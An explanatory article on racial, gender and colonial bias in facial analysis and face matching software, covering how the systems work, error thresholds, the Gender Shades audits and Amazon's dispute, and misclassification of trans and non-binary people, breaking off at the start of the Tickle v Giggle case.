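# Sexist, racist and colonial patterns in facial analysis and automated classification

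## How machines classify and match faces, and what counts as bias

Facial analysis software assigns a face to a category, such as male or female, an age band or an emotion. Face matching software compares faces to decide whether they show the same person. Police forces, border agencies, shops and phone makers use one or the other, and some products combine them. Researchers have known for decades that the results differ between groups. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests such software, reported in 2003 that algorithms had more trouble recognising women than men, and young people than older ones. Later studies found that the software also performs worse on darker-skinned people and transgender people. Other critics have attacked the categories themselves,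 some of which are insulting, lack a scientific basis or come from colonial science. The same disputes extend to programs that tag ordinary photographs or score people using government records about them.

In public debate, people often call both analysis and matching "facial recognition", and so do lawmakers. The US Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes one bill that would extend the term to software that infers emotion and another that would limit it to software that establishes identity. In 2023, NIST split its testing programme into one track for matching and another for analysis.

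### From a photograph to a list of numbers

Both kinds of software begin in much the same way. A detector finds a face in the image, and the program then rotates, centres and shrinks it. The resulting picture is often 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, then turns the pixels into a list of numbers that describes the face.

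A classifier converts that list into a score for each available category and returns the category with the highest score. Unless its developer has added a way to return no answer, it assigns one of those categories to every face it processes.

Matching software keeps the list, which engineers call a template, and compares it with the template of another face. The program treats each template as a point in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance between the points. It then produces a similarity score, which is higher when the points are closer. People often read the score as a probability, which the National Academies warn against. Each developer chooses its own scale (one runs from 0 to 19,000), so the same score from two products may not mean the same thing.

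Verification compares one face with one other, as when a phone checks that the user is its owner or a passport gate checks a traveller against their passport photograph. Identification compares one face (the probe image) with a database of faces (the gallery), which may hold police mugshots, driving licence photographs or pictures a company has copied from the web.

The difference matters for reading the evidence. Gender Shades, the 2018 audit that found commercial gender classifiers least accurate for darker-skinned women, tested no matching software at all, though popular accounts often treat it as a test of face recognition. (An audit is a test of a working system, often by outsiders, that reports results for each group of people.)

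### Learning from labelled examples

People recognise objects easily but cannot write down the rules they use. Machine learning does not need those rules because the computer is given many examples labelled with the correct answers, called training data, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness. For a gender classifier, the examples are photographs, each with a label such as "male" or "female". A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers so that the correct label scores higher.

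To train a network to match faces, each photograph is labeled with the person's identity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the simplest form of this training, which adjusts the network to raise the similarity score for two photographs of the same person and lower it for photographs of different people. Facebook's researchers showed in 2014 that this works well with enough photographs, using between 800 and 1,200 of each of 4,030 people. The trained network can also compare people who were not in the training data.

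Building these systems involves human choices, and an early one is which photographs to use. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection, drew on captioned pictures from Yahoo news stories, and 77.5% of its images show men. Including equal numbers of images from each group doesn't guarantee that the groups are shown in the same way. BUPT-Balancedface, a later collection, has the same number of images for each of four racial groups, but other researchers found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. The origin of the data also seems to affect performance. Western algorithms have done better on white faces than on East Asian ones, and the reverse has been true of algorithms from East Asia.

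Balancing a dataset by race also requires someone to choose the categories, such as the four groups in *BUPT-Balancedface*. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of racial labels in computer vision, shows that such groups have little coherence. A "South Asian" category should include people in Northeast India whose features may be more common in East Asia, and it is unclear where the hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa belong.

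Bias can also come from the people who label the data. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give a hypothetical example of two colleagues. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces because it has too little data on them, and its results for women improve when she adds many more photographs of women. The other has trained a program on human ratings of job candidates, and it seldom predicts that a woman will be suitable. Adding more women doesn't help, because the new examples carry the same kind of rating. The program already had plenty of data, but its labels recorded what assessors thought of the candidates rather than how qualified they were.

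Two more choices come after training: where to set the bar for a match, and what to do with the answer.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

In face matching, a false positive is a reported match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a missed match between two photographs of the same person. In classification, a false positive is a label applied to someone it does not fit, and a false negative is a failure to apply a label to someone it fits. The match threshold is the similarity score above which the software reports a possible match. The system's owner sets this threshold, often on the seller's advice.

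Suppose a ferry company checks passengers' faces against the photographs on their season tickets. To test the software, staff run 10,000 pairs of photographs that show the same person and 10,000 pairs that show two different people. Of the different-person pairs, 9,000 come from a larger group of passengers and 1,000 from a smaller group. The results, all invented, look like this:

| Threshold | False negatives, all passengers | False positives, all passengers | False positives, larger group | False positives, smaller group |
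|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 (1%) | 300 (3%) | 180 (2%) | 120 (12%) |
| 0.75 | 400 (4%) | 75 (0.75%) | 45 (0.5%) | 30 (3%) |
| 0.90 | 1,500 (15%) | 19 (0.19%) | 9 (0.1%) | 10 (1%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts false positives from 300 to 19 but increases false negatives from 100 to 1,500. Which setting is better depends on how serious it is to send an honest passenger to the ticket desk (a false negative) compared with letting a stranger travel on someone else's ticket (a false positive).

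In the top row, at 0.60, the software correctly judges 19,600 of the 20,000 pairs, or 98%. Yet it is wrong about 12% of the different-person pairs in the smaller group, six times the rate in the larger one. The smaller group makes up too little of the test to lower the overall score much. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recommend reporting accuracy by group for this reason. Grouping by a single trait may not be enough, because the results for all women and for all darker-skinned people can both look tolerable while the software does badly on darker-skinned women. Only an intersectional result, one for the combination of traits, will reveal this. The benchmark, the fixed set of test examples, must also contain enough of the people in question to produce such a result.

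In the bottom row, at 0.90, the gap between the groups has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 0.9, while the ratio between them has grown from six to ten. Someone could therefore present the same result as progress by quoting the gap or as failure by quoting the ratio. The Federation of American Scientists gives more weight to the gap in actual use, but warns that most tests use good photographs, and that a high ratio in those tests may predict a large gap when the pictures come from a surveillance camera.

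Real ratios can be far higher than the ferry company's. NIST measures false positives by comparing different people of the same sex, age band and region of birth. For the top-performing system in March 2025, the false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The federation adds that estimates for narrow groups are noisy, and that faulty identity labels in some countries' records may inflate the figure. Across the ten best systems, the average rate for all West Africans was about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company also describes a gap between racial groups, but puts it at a factor of only about 1.5 in practice.

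False negatives vary much less between groups than false positives do, and they have different causes. They occur when the same person looks different in two pictures because of ageing, a new hairstyle or bad light. Dark skin is underexposed more often because it reflects less light. The main remedy is better cameras and lighting. According to the National Academies, there is a consensus that developers must address unequal false positives, for instance by training on more varied faces.

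Identification is harder with a larger gallery, because every face in it is another chance of a false match. Testers therefore use the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return somebody. In criminal investigations, police commonly run searches with no threshold, so the software lists the most similar faces whether or not the right one is there. The false positive identification rate of the software alone is then 100%, and avoiding a false match depends entirely on the officer who reviews the list. If that officer wrongly accepts a stranger's face only 1% of the time, the chance of accepting at least one face from a list of 50 strangers is still about 40%.

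Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, concludes from such dependence on context that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. This caution is useful because an error rate describes the software under test conditions, and somebody still has to ask who runs the searches, on whom, and what follows a match. But without error rates, nobody would know which people face the greater risk.

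### Unequal error and wrong categories

The Federation of American Scientists defines bias in face matching as making more errors for some demographic groups than for the general population. This definition works because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Many labels in facial analysis have no such correct answer. If a program labels faces "trustworthy", its training data can record only whom the labellers trusted, so a high accuracy score means that the program reproduces their opinion.

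There are two different complaints about these systems. One is that a system makes more errors for some groups than for others. The other is that it should not sort people that way at all, because the category is insulting, baseless or too narrow for the people it covers. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) makes a similar distinction between training data with too few examples of a group and classes that build in particular beliefs, such as a binary definition of gender. Equal error rates for every group would resolve the first complaint but not the second. For example, a classifier that labels everyone male or female could be equally accurate for men and women of every skin tone and still have no correct label for a non-binary person.

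Philosophers have an older version of the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, in which one person fares worse than another, from non-comparative ones, in which a person fares worse than anybody should. Improving a system for the disadvantaged group can answer a comparative complaint, but so can making it worse for everyone else. Equality alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a system treats anyone well.

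*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) distinguishes allocational harms, where a group loses access to jobs, loans or housing, from representational harms, where a system's output makes other people think less of the group. An insulting tag on a photograph may do representational harm even if nobody loses a job because of it.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the second chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, argues that whether anyone has the right to use a system at all comes before whether it treats groups fairly. In its example of facial analysis, narrowing the racial gap in error rates does not address the concerns of people who fear the technology as an instrument of oppression. The chapter also warns that critics often focus on unequal error rates because that case is easier to make, and companies can then equalise the rates without answering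 the larger objection. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) agrees, arguing that a debate about how to use a power fairly already accepts that someone may hold it.

That order is logical, but what comes later in it can be more urgent. People whom police stop because of a false match have a grievance now, whether or not anyone has settled what the police may do with cameras.

### Racist or sexist without intent

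A system can be racist or sexist in its effects even if nobody who built it meant any harm. In *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) describe how photographers, from the 1840s on, adjusted chemicals, apertures and lighting until white faces looked right, while darker faces remained the "problem" for more than a century. Software can repeat this pattern. One family of face detectors searches for the dark and light patches made by eyes, cheekbones and nose. The method depends on contrast between the skin and the whites of the eyes, so it has more difficulty detecting dark skin, and a team that never tests on dark skin will not notice.

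Some commentators object to calling algorithms racist or biased. Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?* (2019) argues that an algorithm cannot be racist because machines have no opinions, but grants that their results can expose the troubling roots of some data. A biometrics trade association also objected to calling unequal error rates bias, arguing that machines have no emotions and do what people program them to do. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* replied that programmers have points of view and blind spots.

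Sandvig and colleagues imagine a surveillance program that picks people out by skin colour. Judged by its consequences, the algorithm cannot be racist by itself, since a difference in daylight alone might make the same code produce racist results in Singapore but not in Finland. They also consider the view that some uses of race are wrong whatever the consequences, as American civil rights law holds for certain decisions. On that view, one can object to the rule in the code without waiting to see whom it hurts.

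The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, by contrast, denies that such results are mere accidents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises her argument as saying that bias against racial minorities is often built in, and that talk of progress and efficiency hides it. The objection about emotions answers only those who attribute attitudes to software, and few of its critics do. It does not answer claims about the software's effects or the categories people wrote into the code.

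Writers who describe a pattern as colonial mean that a way of sorting people, taking their data or testing systems on them continues relations formed under colonial rule. Colonial governments classified the people they ruled using categories those people had no part in choosing. A modern system may fit the pattern by reusing those categories. It may also fit if a foreign company collects faces in a former colony, on terms the residents did not set, to improve a product whose profits go abroad. The product might well become more accurate for those residents, but the complaint would remain because it concerns who decides and who gains.

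## Gender Shades: commercial gender classifiers and darker-skinned women

In the 2015–16 academic year Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), added face-tracking code from the internet to one of her projects. She told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) that the code worked for her lighter-skinned colleagues but did not consistently detect her face until she put on a white mask. She then tried commercial programs on photographs of herself. According to MIT News, several detected no face, and when the programs did detect a face, they consistently misclassified her gender.

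A few photographs of one person could not show whether such programs failed darker-skinned women in general. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, joined Buolamwini to find out. In *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), they tested gender classifiers from three companies on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The classifiers were wrong for 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

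### A benchmark of legislators

Existing benchmarks contained too few darker-skinned women to test how well gender classifiers worked on them. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two of these benchmarks by skin type. IJB-A, a US government benchmark designed to be geographically diverse, included 500 people, of whom 79.6% had lighter skin and only 22 were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for age and gender classifiers, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

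Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. They used photos of legislators because legislators are public figures and parliaments post their official portraits online under permissive licences. They wanted roughly equal numbers of men and women, and skin types from both ends of the range, so they picked three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) with many women in parliament. South Africa and Sweden supplied well over half of the faces, while Iceland supplied only 63.

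Gender Shades labelled skin type instead of race because a racial category can cover many shades. A benchmark of lighter-skinned black people would reveal little about how a program treats darker-skinned ones, and racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. The paper used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which runs from Type I (lightest) to Type VI (darkest). Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist settled the final skin types. Because labels based on photographs can easily be off by one type, the paper merged Types I to III into a "lighter" group and Types IV to VI into a "darker" one. It labelled gender based on each legislator's name, title and appearance.

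The three services came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. Each company sold its service to developers to build into their own products. None published its accuracy on any gender benchmark or described its training data. In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through all three and compared each answer, "male" or "female", with their own label.

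### The errors in each group

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the benchmark but at least 61% of each service's errors. Face++ made hardly any mistakes on darker-skinned men, and its error rate for darker-skinned women was almost six times its rate for lighter-skinned women. Finding these gaps required analyzing skin type and gender together, because they don't show in its error rates of 16.5% for all darker-skinned people and 21.3% for all women.

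The paper also gives the results as "positive predictive value", or PPV. Statisticians normally use that term for something else: of all the faces a program labels female, the share that really are women. In *Gender Shades* the figure is simply the share of each group that the program classified correctly. IBM's scores can be turned back into numbers of people, using the size of each group:

| Group | People | Share correct | Correct | Wrong |
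|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 65.3% | 177 | 94 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 88.0% | 280 | 38 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 92.9% | 275 | 21 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 99.7% | 384 | 1 |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 87.9% | 1,116 | 154 |

IBM's program was right about 1,116 of 1,270 people, an overall score of 87.9%. That score depends heavily on who is in the benchmark. If the people in IJB-A had replaced the legislators, the program would have scored 94.9% with the same accuracy on each group as before, because almost 60% of the people in IJB-A are lighter-skinned men.

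Merging skin types into broader groups also hides some variation. Buolamwini told Congress that the highest error rate among women with the worst-affected of the six skin types was 47%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The sample included 271 darker-skinned women, so chance could shift IBM's 34.7% error rate for them by about six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap.

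### Photographs, skin and faces

Even a gap this large could have come from differences in photo quality. The European parliaments' portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so the programs may have made more errors on darker-skinned people because their pictures were worse. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members and whose portraits had consistent lighting and poses and a resolution comparable to the European ones.

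The pattern also held within the South African photographs alone. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. IBM's program misclassified 33.1% of the same women and Face++ misclassified 36.0%, while neither had an error rate above 5.7% for any other group. Differences between countries' photographs therefore cannot account for the whole gap.

The South African check leaves other explanations open. One camera under one set of lights may still underexpose darker faces. Skin type also correlates with other traits, such as face shape or how women in a country wear their hair, which Gender Shades raises as a possible explanation. The comparison group included only 27 lighter-skinned women, and a program that makes no mistakes on 27 people could still have a true error rate of around 10%.

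Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of other facial features. Most of them worked at IBM and were testing their own employer's classifier. The original benchmark's terms of use prevented them from using it, so they collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. They changed only the brightness of the skin in each picture. IBM's classifier gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). If dark skin caused the errors, lightening the faces of dark-skinned women should have moved their scores towards 0.

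After a simple change in brightness, 86.6% of scores stayed within 0.1 of their original values. A slower method that produced more realistic pictures left 76.6% within that range. The researchers concluded that skin type alone has a minimal effect on the result.

That is slightly stronger than their results support. The more realistic method did shift the average score slightly towards "female", and the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. It also corrected the label for nine of the 212 dark-skinned women, about a quarter of those the classifier had originally got wrong. Lightening a finished picture also can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, so the experiment does not test the effect of bad exposure. Even so, most of the errors remained after the skin was changed, so something else about the faces must have contributed to them.

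Hair length was an obvious possible explanation, since 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women in the sample had short hair. IBM's program correctly classified 75% of dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. The figures for light-skinned women were 90% and 99.5%, so a gap between skin tones remained at either length. The researchers also trained classifiers on pictures cropped so tightly that no hair was visible, and these still did worse on dark-skinned women.

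Muthukumar and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of a face that would lead a program to classify it as female. IBM's service didn't allow this kind of inspection, so they trained their own simple classifier on photographs of celebrities. Lips, eyes and cheeks were enough, and the lips looked pink or red, probably because famous women often wear heavy make-up in photographs. The experiment shows how a program could learn a narrow idea of what a woman looks like and apply it to everyone, though it can't show what IBM's product had learned. If this is the cause of the errors, adding more dark-skinned film stars to the training data may not help a program correctly classify a senator with short hair and no lipstick. The researchers recommend training photographs that vary by profession, culture and income as well as ethnicity.

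### A second audit

In December 2017, before publishing *Gender Shades*, the authors warned the companies by sending each one the paper with the company names removed, much as security researchers tell a manufacturer about a flaw before they tell the public. The version naming the companies came out in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after the warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

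Raji and Buolamwini (2019) checked whether the new versions were better in *Actionable Auditing*. Inioluwa Deborah Raji was then an undergraduate at the University of Toronto. On 21 August 2018 the pair ran the same benchmark through the three original services and two more. No company had yet received the benchmark. They added Amazon because it was promoting its face software to police, and Kairos, a small American company, because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

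| Service | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

All three original companies had cut their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women, without becoming less accurate overall. Every service still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women. The speed of the change makes it hard to argue that dark skin is too difficult for cameras or software. The companies could also have found the problem earlier. The head of quality assurance at one company told Buolamwini, with regret, that it had not tested darker-skinned faces because doing so would have taken more effort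 than it needed to sell the product.

Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once put pressure on each of them to respond. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the first audit when they announced their updates, which supports their argument. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, since nobody had measured them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Kairos released a new algorithm in October 2018 and credited the research, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

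Some of the improvement may also be specific to portraits of these legislators, because *Gender Shades* described its sources well enough for a company to rebuild the benchmark and tune its product to it. The follow-up also left out any face that a program failed to detect. That is reasonable for measuring gender labels, but the error rates therefore exclude detection failures, the problem that first led Buolamwini to put on a mask.

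The companies publicly attributed their progress to better training data but did not disclose enough for outsiders to check. IBM also built a collection of a million photographs to represent a wider range of faces, and described its contact with Buolamwini as "very fruitful", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). The collection drew a new complaint because it came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users had allowed others to reuse their pictures but could hardly have agreed to their use in face recognition research.

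### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results as soon as they became public in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called the paper misleading. Rekognition can both label a face as male or female and match it against a database.

Wood's main objection was that the auditors had tested the wrong feature. Police use Rekognition to match faces, and according to Wood its gender labels rely on different technology and training data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took Amazon's side. Its *Note to Press* (2019) described facial analysis and recognition "as different as apple trees and apple sauce".

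Wood was right that the audit did not measure matching. Its 31.4% error rate in gender labels can't be used to work out how often Rekognition would confuse a stranger with a wanted man. But 26 researchers, a number that later grew to more than 70, replied in an open letter that they were arguing only that bias in gender classification is a reason to worry about bias in matching, especially when police use it. The signatories included a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. In December 2019 NIST published a test of 189 matching algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The test did not include Rekognition,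 but its results justified the researchers' worry about matching for much of the industry.

Amazon also objected to the settings. The auditors had used a version from before a November 2018 update and had not stated a confidence threshold. Amazon advised police to use only matches with at least 99% confidence. AWS compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces at that threshold and found no false matches. This is a good result, but it does not show how the system performs at lower thresholds or how many genuine matches it missed. The open letter pointed out that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of two police forces known to use Rekognition, had admitted not following Amazon's advice.

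IBM's figures show how much a confidence threshold can change a measured error rate. After its update, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, whereas the auditors took whichever label had the higher score. Discarding uncertain answers can be sensible if the product also returns no label for them, but the discarded faces may not be a random selection. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so these women would probably go unlabelled more often.

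AWS had also run its own gender test on the newer version, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and reported no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The researchers replied that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type. One of the groups, "African American", covers many skin shades, so a high error rate for the darkest-skinned women might not show in the group's average.

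Wood added that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the audit. Buolamwini answered that her method had been public since her 2017 thesis and that the photographs were available for non-commercial use. IBM and Microsoft could not accept those terms, but they had collected similar photographs and obtained comparable results. Wood also complained that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate. Buolamwini said she had written to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking the company to stop supplying police, and had received no direct answer.

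In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini (2019) argued that police and other customers could abuse these services no matter how accurate they were. She called on Amazon to end their use in policing and government surveillance, and to submit its models to NIST for testing.

### The companies stop selling to police

Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for more than a year. In June 2020, large protests over racism and policing spread across the United States after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft then changed their policies within days of one another. IBM shut down its face recognition service and left the market. Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for one year, then extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to American police until a federal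 law regulated it.

The audits contributed to these decisions, though it is hard to say how much. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and members of Congress had been citing them in letters for two years, and some cities had already banned official use of the technology. But the companies acted only when the protests made policing itself the issue, and by then Microsoft had almost closed the gap in its gender classifier. Microsoft's promise makes more sense as a response to concerns about who should have such a tool than to the error rates.

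Microsoft went further in 2022, announcing that it would retire the features of its face service that guess a person's gender, age or emotions. IBM's product has also been withdrawn, so two of the three products in the original audit are no longer sold in their old form, and the error rates from 2017 and 2018 do not show how today's gender classifiers perform. More recent work has found failures in groups the first audits did not examine. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested two commercial tools and found high error rates in gender labels for men with Down syndrome.

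### Skin scales, binary labels and a small benchmark

The Fitzpatrick scale is a coarse measure for auditing facial classifiers. It was designed to predict how skin reacts to sunlight, and three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, which leaves three for most of the world's population. The Monk Skin Tone scale, which the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten shades and divides darker skin more finely. An audit that used it might find errors that are hidden when results are averaged within each Fitzpatrick type. Someone would still have to judge the shade from a photograph, though, and lighting can make the same face look lighter or darker.

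The benchmark is also small, with 1,270 people, all of them politicians posing for official portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru call this an optimistic sample and expect higher error rates on ordinary snapshots with bad light and odd angles. The benchmark covers African and European countries but none in Asia or the Americas. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Face++ partly to see whether a Chinese product would do better on Asian faces, as earlier research on matching had suggested, but they could not test this with their benchmark.

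The audit used the companies' own gender categories. All three services returned only "male" or "female", and the companies did not explain in their documentation whether this meant sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru call the binary reductive and acknowledge that it does not address transgender people, but they needed labels that matched the products. They assigned those labels partly by appearance, without asking the legislators, so a result counted as correct in *Gender Shades* if it matched their judgment of how a legislator presented.

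## Gender classification of transgender and non-binary people

Audits that judge gender partly by appearance, such as Gender Shades, can reveal little about how classifiers perform on people whose gender strangers often misjudge. These include many transgender (trans) people, whose gender differs from the sex on their original birth record, and non-binary people, who are not simply men or women. In 2019, three researchers compared the gender labels produced by four commercial classifiers with how people described themselves on Instagram. On average, the classifiers correctly classified 97.6% of photographs tagged "man" but only 70.5% of those tagged "trans man".

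### Binary, fixed and visible

A developer who trains a classifier to answer only "male" or "female" assumes that everyone is one or the other and that a photograph of the face shows which. Many developers also treat gender as fixed. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes, a trans doctoral student at the University of Washington, examined how common these assumptions were in research. Keyes searched seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences and found 58 papers, from 1995 to 2017, that either presented gender classifiers or used gender to test a more general method.

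| Papers | Total | Treat gender as binary | Treat it as fixed | Treat it as physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about gender | 28 | 26 (92.9%) | 20 (71.4%) | 23 (82.1%) |
| Gender only as a test case | 30 | 29 (96.7%) | 22 (73.3%) | 12 (40%) |
| All | 58 | 55 (94.8%) | 42 (72.4%) | 35 (60.3%) |

The "binary" column is the most reliable, because a paper's own labels usually show whether it treats gender as binary. The "fixed" column depends more on Keyes's interpretation. In one paper, researchers found a photograph labelled "female" and wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig". Keyes infers that they did not consider that the person might be trans. The software classifies each photograph separately, so it doesn't need gender to be fixed. The assumption causes harm later, for instance if a company stores the label and treats a different result the next year as a sign of fraud.

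Keyes also read 12 studies that used such software on people, mostly on social networks. None mentioned trans people or any limit to the software's definition of gender. One team compared the software's results with Twitter profiles. The results matched the profiles of 82% of the users who described themselves with words such as "girl" or "wife", and 86% of those who used words such as "guy" or "husband".

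Some researchers proposed using gender classifiers to monitor toilets and changing rooms and alert an operator whenever someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes warns that a trans person could then have to show identity papers or deal with the police. Others proposed billboards that would show cars to men and dresses to women. A trans man who saw the picture change to a dress as he approached would be in no danger, but he would know that the software had classified him as a woman.

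### Accuracy by self-described gender

Keyes called for an audit with photographs of trans people, and Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker carried one out in *How Computers See Gender* (2019). They first examined ten commercial services. Every gender classifier they found had two values, though Clarifai called its feature "gender appearance" and used "masculine" and "feminine" instead of "male" and "female".

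For the test itself, they asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances which words people use for their gender. They chose seven of these words and collected 350 public Instagram photographs with each as a hashtag. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face, at least three quarters of it visible. They avoided services such as Face++, which reserved the right to reuse customers' pictures, and deleted the photographs afterwards. The table gives the share of each group that the four classifiers labelled correctly:

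| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The average error rate for trans men was about 12 times the rate for photographs tagged "man". Amazon's classifier labelled 134 of the 350 trans men female. Clarifai's, by contrast, did best on trans men and worst on trans women. Scheuerman and his colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, but they suspect it included few or no trans people.

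Chance can't explain gaps this large, since it would shift a result based on 350 photographs by only about five percentage points either way. Some of the men who used the hashtag "man" may be trans, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. People who tag a photograph "trans man" may also differ from other trans men, perhaps because they are at an earlier stage of transition, so the rates may not hold for trans men in general. Microsoft's perfect score for women is based on only 100 photographs, according to the published counts. The study doesn't break down its results by skin tone, although Keyes had asked for an audit that covered race and trans identity together.

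### Why non-binary people never get a correct label

The other three hashtags were "nonbinary", "genderqueer" and "agender" (having no gender). Scheuerman and colleagues put the classifiers' accuracy on these at 0% by definition, because neither of the two available answers could be right. One genderqueer user had written in capitals that nobody should use "girl" or "she" for them, and every classifier labelled their photograph female.

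A low confidence score doesn't make up for the lack of a non-binary label. Kairos, for example, returned scores for "male" and "female" that always added up to 1, so it couldn't give both a low score to indicate "neither". Two nearly equal scores don't indicate that someone is non-binary either. Clarifai's classifier gave almost exactly 0.5 for each label to a young woman standing next to a statue because it had difficulty with the picture, not because of her gender.

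A company could add a third label to its classifier or more photographs of trans people to its training data. More varied photographs might well reduce the errors for trans men and women, and Keyes reports that researchers have built trans-inclusive classifiers that, strictly speaking, worked. But non-binary people have no common appearance for a network to learn, and Keyes objects even to an accurate classifier. Keyes argues that people know their own gender and others can't assign it to them, so a trans-inclusive system that assigns gender without asking is a "contradiction in terms".

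People who define men and women by their sex at birth will reject Keyes's premise, but the classifier is unreliable by their definition too, because a face does not reliably reveal sex at birth. Training software to recognise people as trans would also be dangerous, since a hostile government could use it to find them. Scheuerman and his colleagues therefore warn developers to weigh that risk before trying to make a dataset more inclusive.

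### Tickle v Giggle

An Australian court case depended on how a company had combined a gender classifier with human review. Sally Grover founded Giggle for Girls, a women-only social networking app. New users uploaded a selfie, and software from Kairos classified it. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose birth certificate records her as female, signed up in about February 2021, and the software accepted her photograph.

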